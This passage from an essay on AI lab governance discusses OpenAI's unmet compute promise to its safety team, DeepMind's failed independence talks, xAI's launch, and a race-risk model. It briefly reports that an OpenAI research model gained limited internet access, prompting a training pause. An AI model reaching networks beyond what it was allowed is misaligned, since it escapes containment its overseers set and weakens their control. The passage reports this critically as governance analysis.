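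The team does not seem to have received even that. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with its work, that the team had never received close to its 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Both leaders left that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI failed every test of learning in this case. It had not said in advance what would justify giving the team less, it kept computing power it had promised the team, and outsiders learned of the dispute from a departing leader and anonymous sources. The case also shows how a promise can fail without anyone deciding to break it. Each refused request may have looked reasonable when a product launch was approaching and chips were scarce. An independent officer with the right to report the team's actual share to the board each quarter could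 easily have caught the shortfall, because counting chips requires no judgment about the risks of AI.

OpenAI did better in one respect in 2026, by pausing some of its work. In August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. From September 20 to October 1 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then resumed frontier training with live internet access cut off.

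These pauses delayed OpenAI in a close race and led to a lasting change. Unlike Anthropic's November delay, however, they followed visible failures. Even Stockton Rush retired his first hull after it cracked. Pausing after a model has reached the internet shows that a founder will respond to a visible failure. It is harder for a founder to pause when a model has only ambiguously passed its tests and a competitor is about to launch.

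### DeepMind and xAI

After Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence to protect their mission. They wanted a legal structure like those non-profits use, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later, after the success of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in charge of the combined group.

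The founders stated their reasons long before the outcome and pressed them for years, so there is little reason to doubt their sincerity. They failed because they had already sold the company. A founder who plans to raise money first and arrange safeguards later runs a similar risk, because investors will by then have a say in the safeguards. The founders' decision to stay after Google's refusal could have been a sound judgment that they would do more good inside the company, or a rationalisation by people who wanted to keep building AI.

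Elon Musk has warned about AI since at least 2014. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. When he introduced it in July, he said he would prefer a pause but did not think one was realistic, so he would try to build AI in a good way.

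Musk may have believed all of this, but a pause would have held back the companies he needed to catch, so signing required no sacrifice from him. Accepting stricter limits on xAI than its competitors accepted would have been a better sign of sincerity. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading developers usually publish, and researchers at competing companies criticised it for that.

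Concern about who would control AI, and how carefully, helped produce several new competitors. Musk and Altman started OpenAI in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk created xAI as an alternative to OpenAI. In the simplest version of the race model, with *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, a team with no rivals takes every precaution, but the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 75% with four. Amodei could reply that the model leaves out a careful newcomer's influence on the other teams. The spread of safety policies after 2023 gives that reply some support, but a founder who had made the race more dangerous could offer it just as sincerely.
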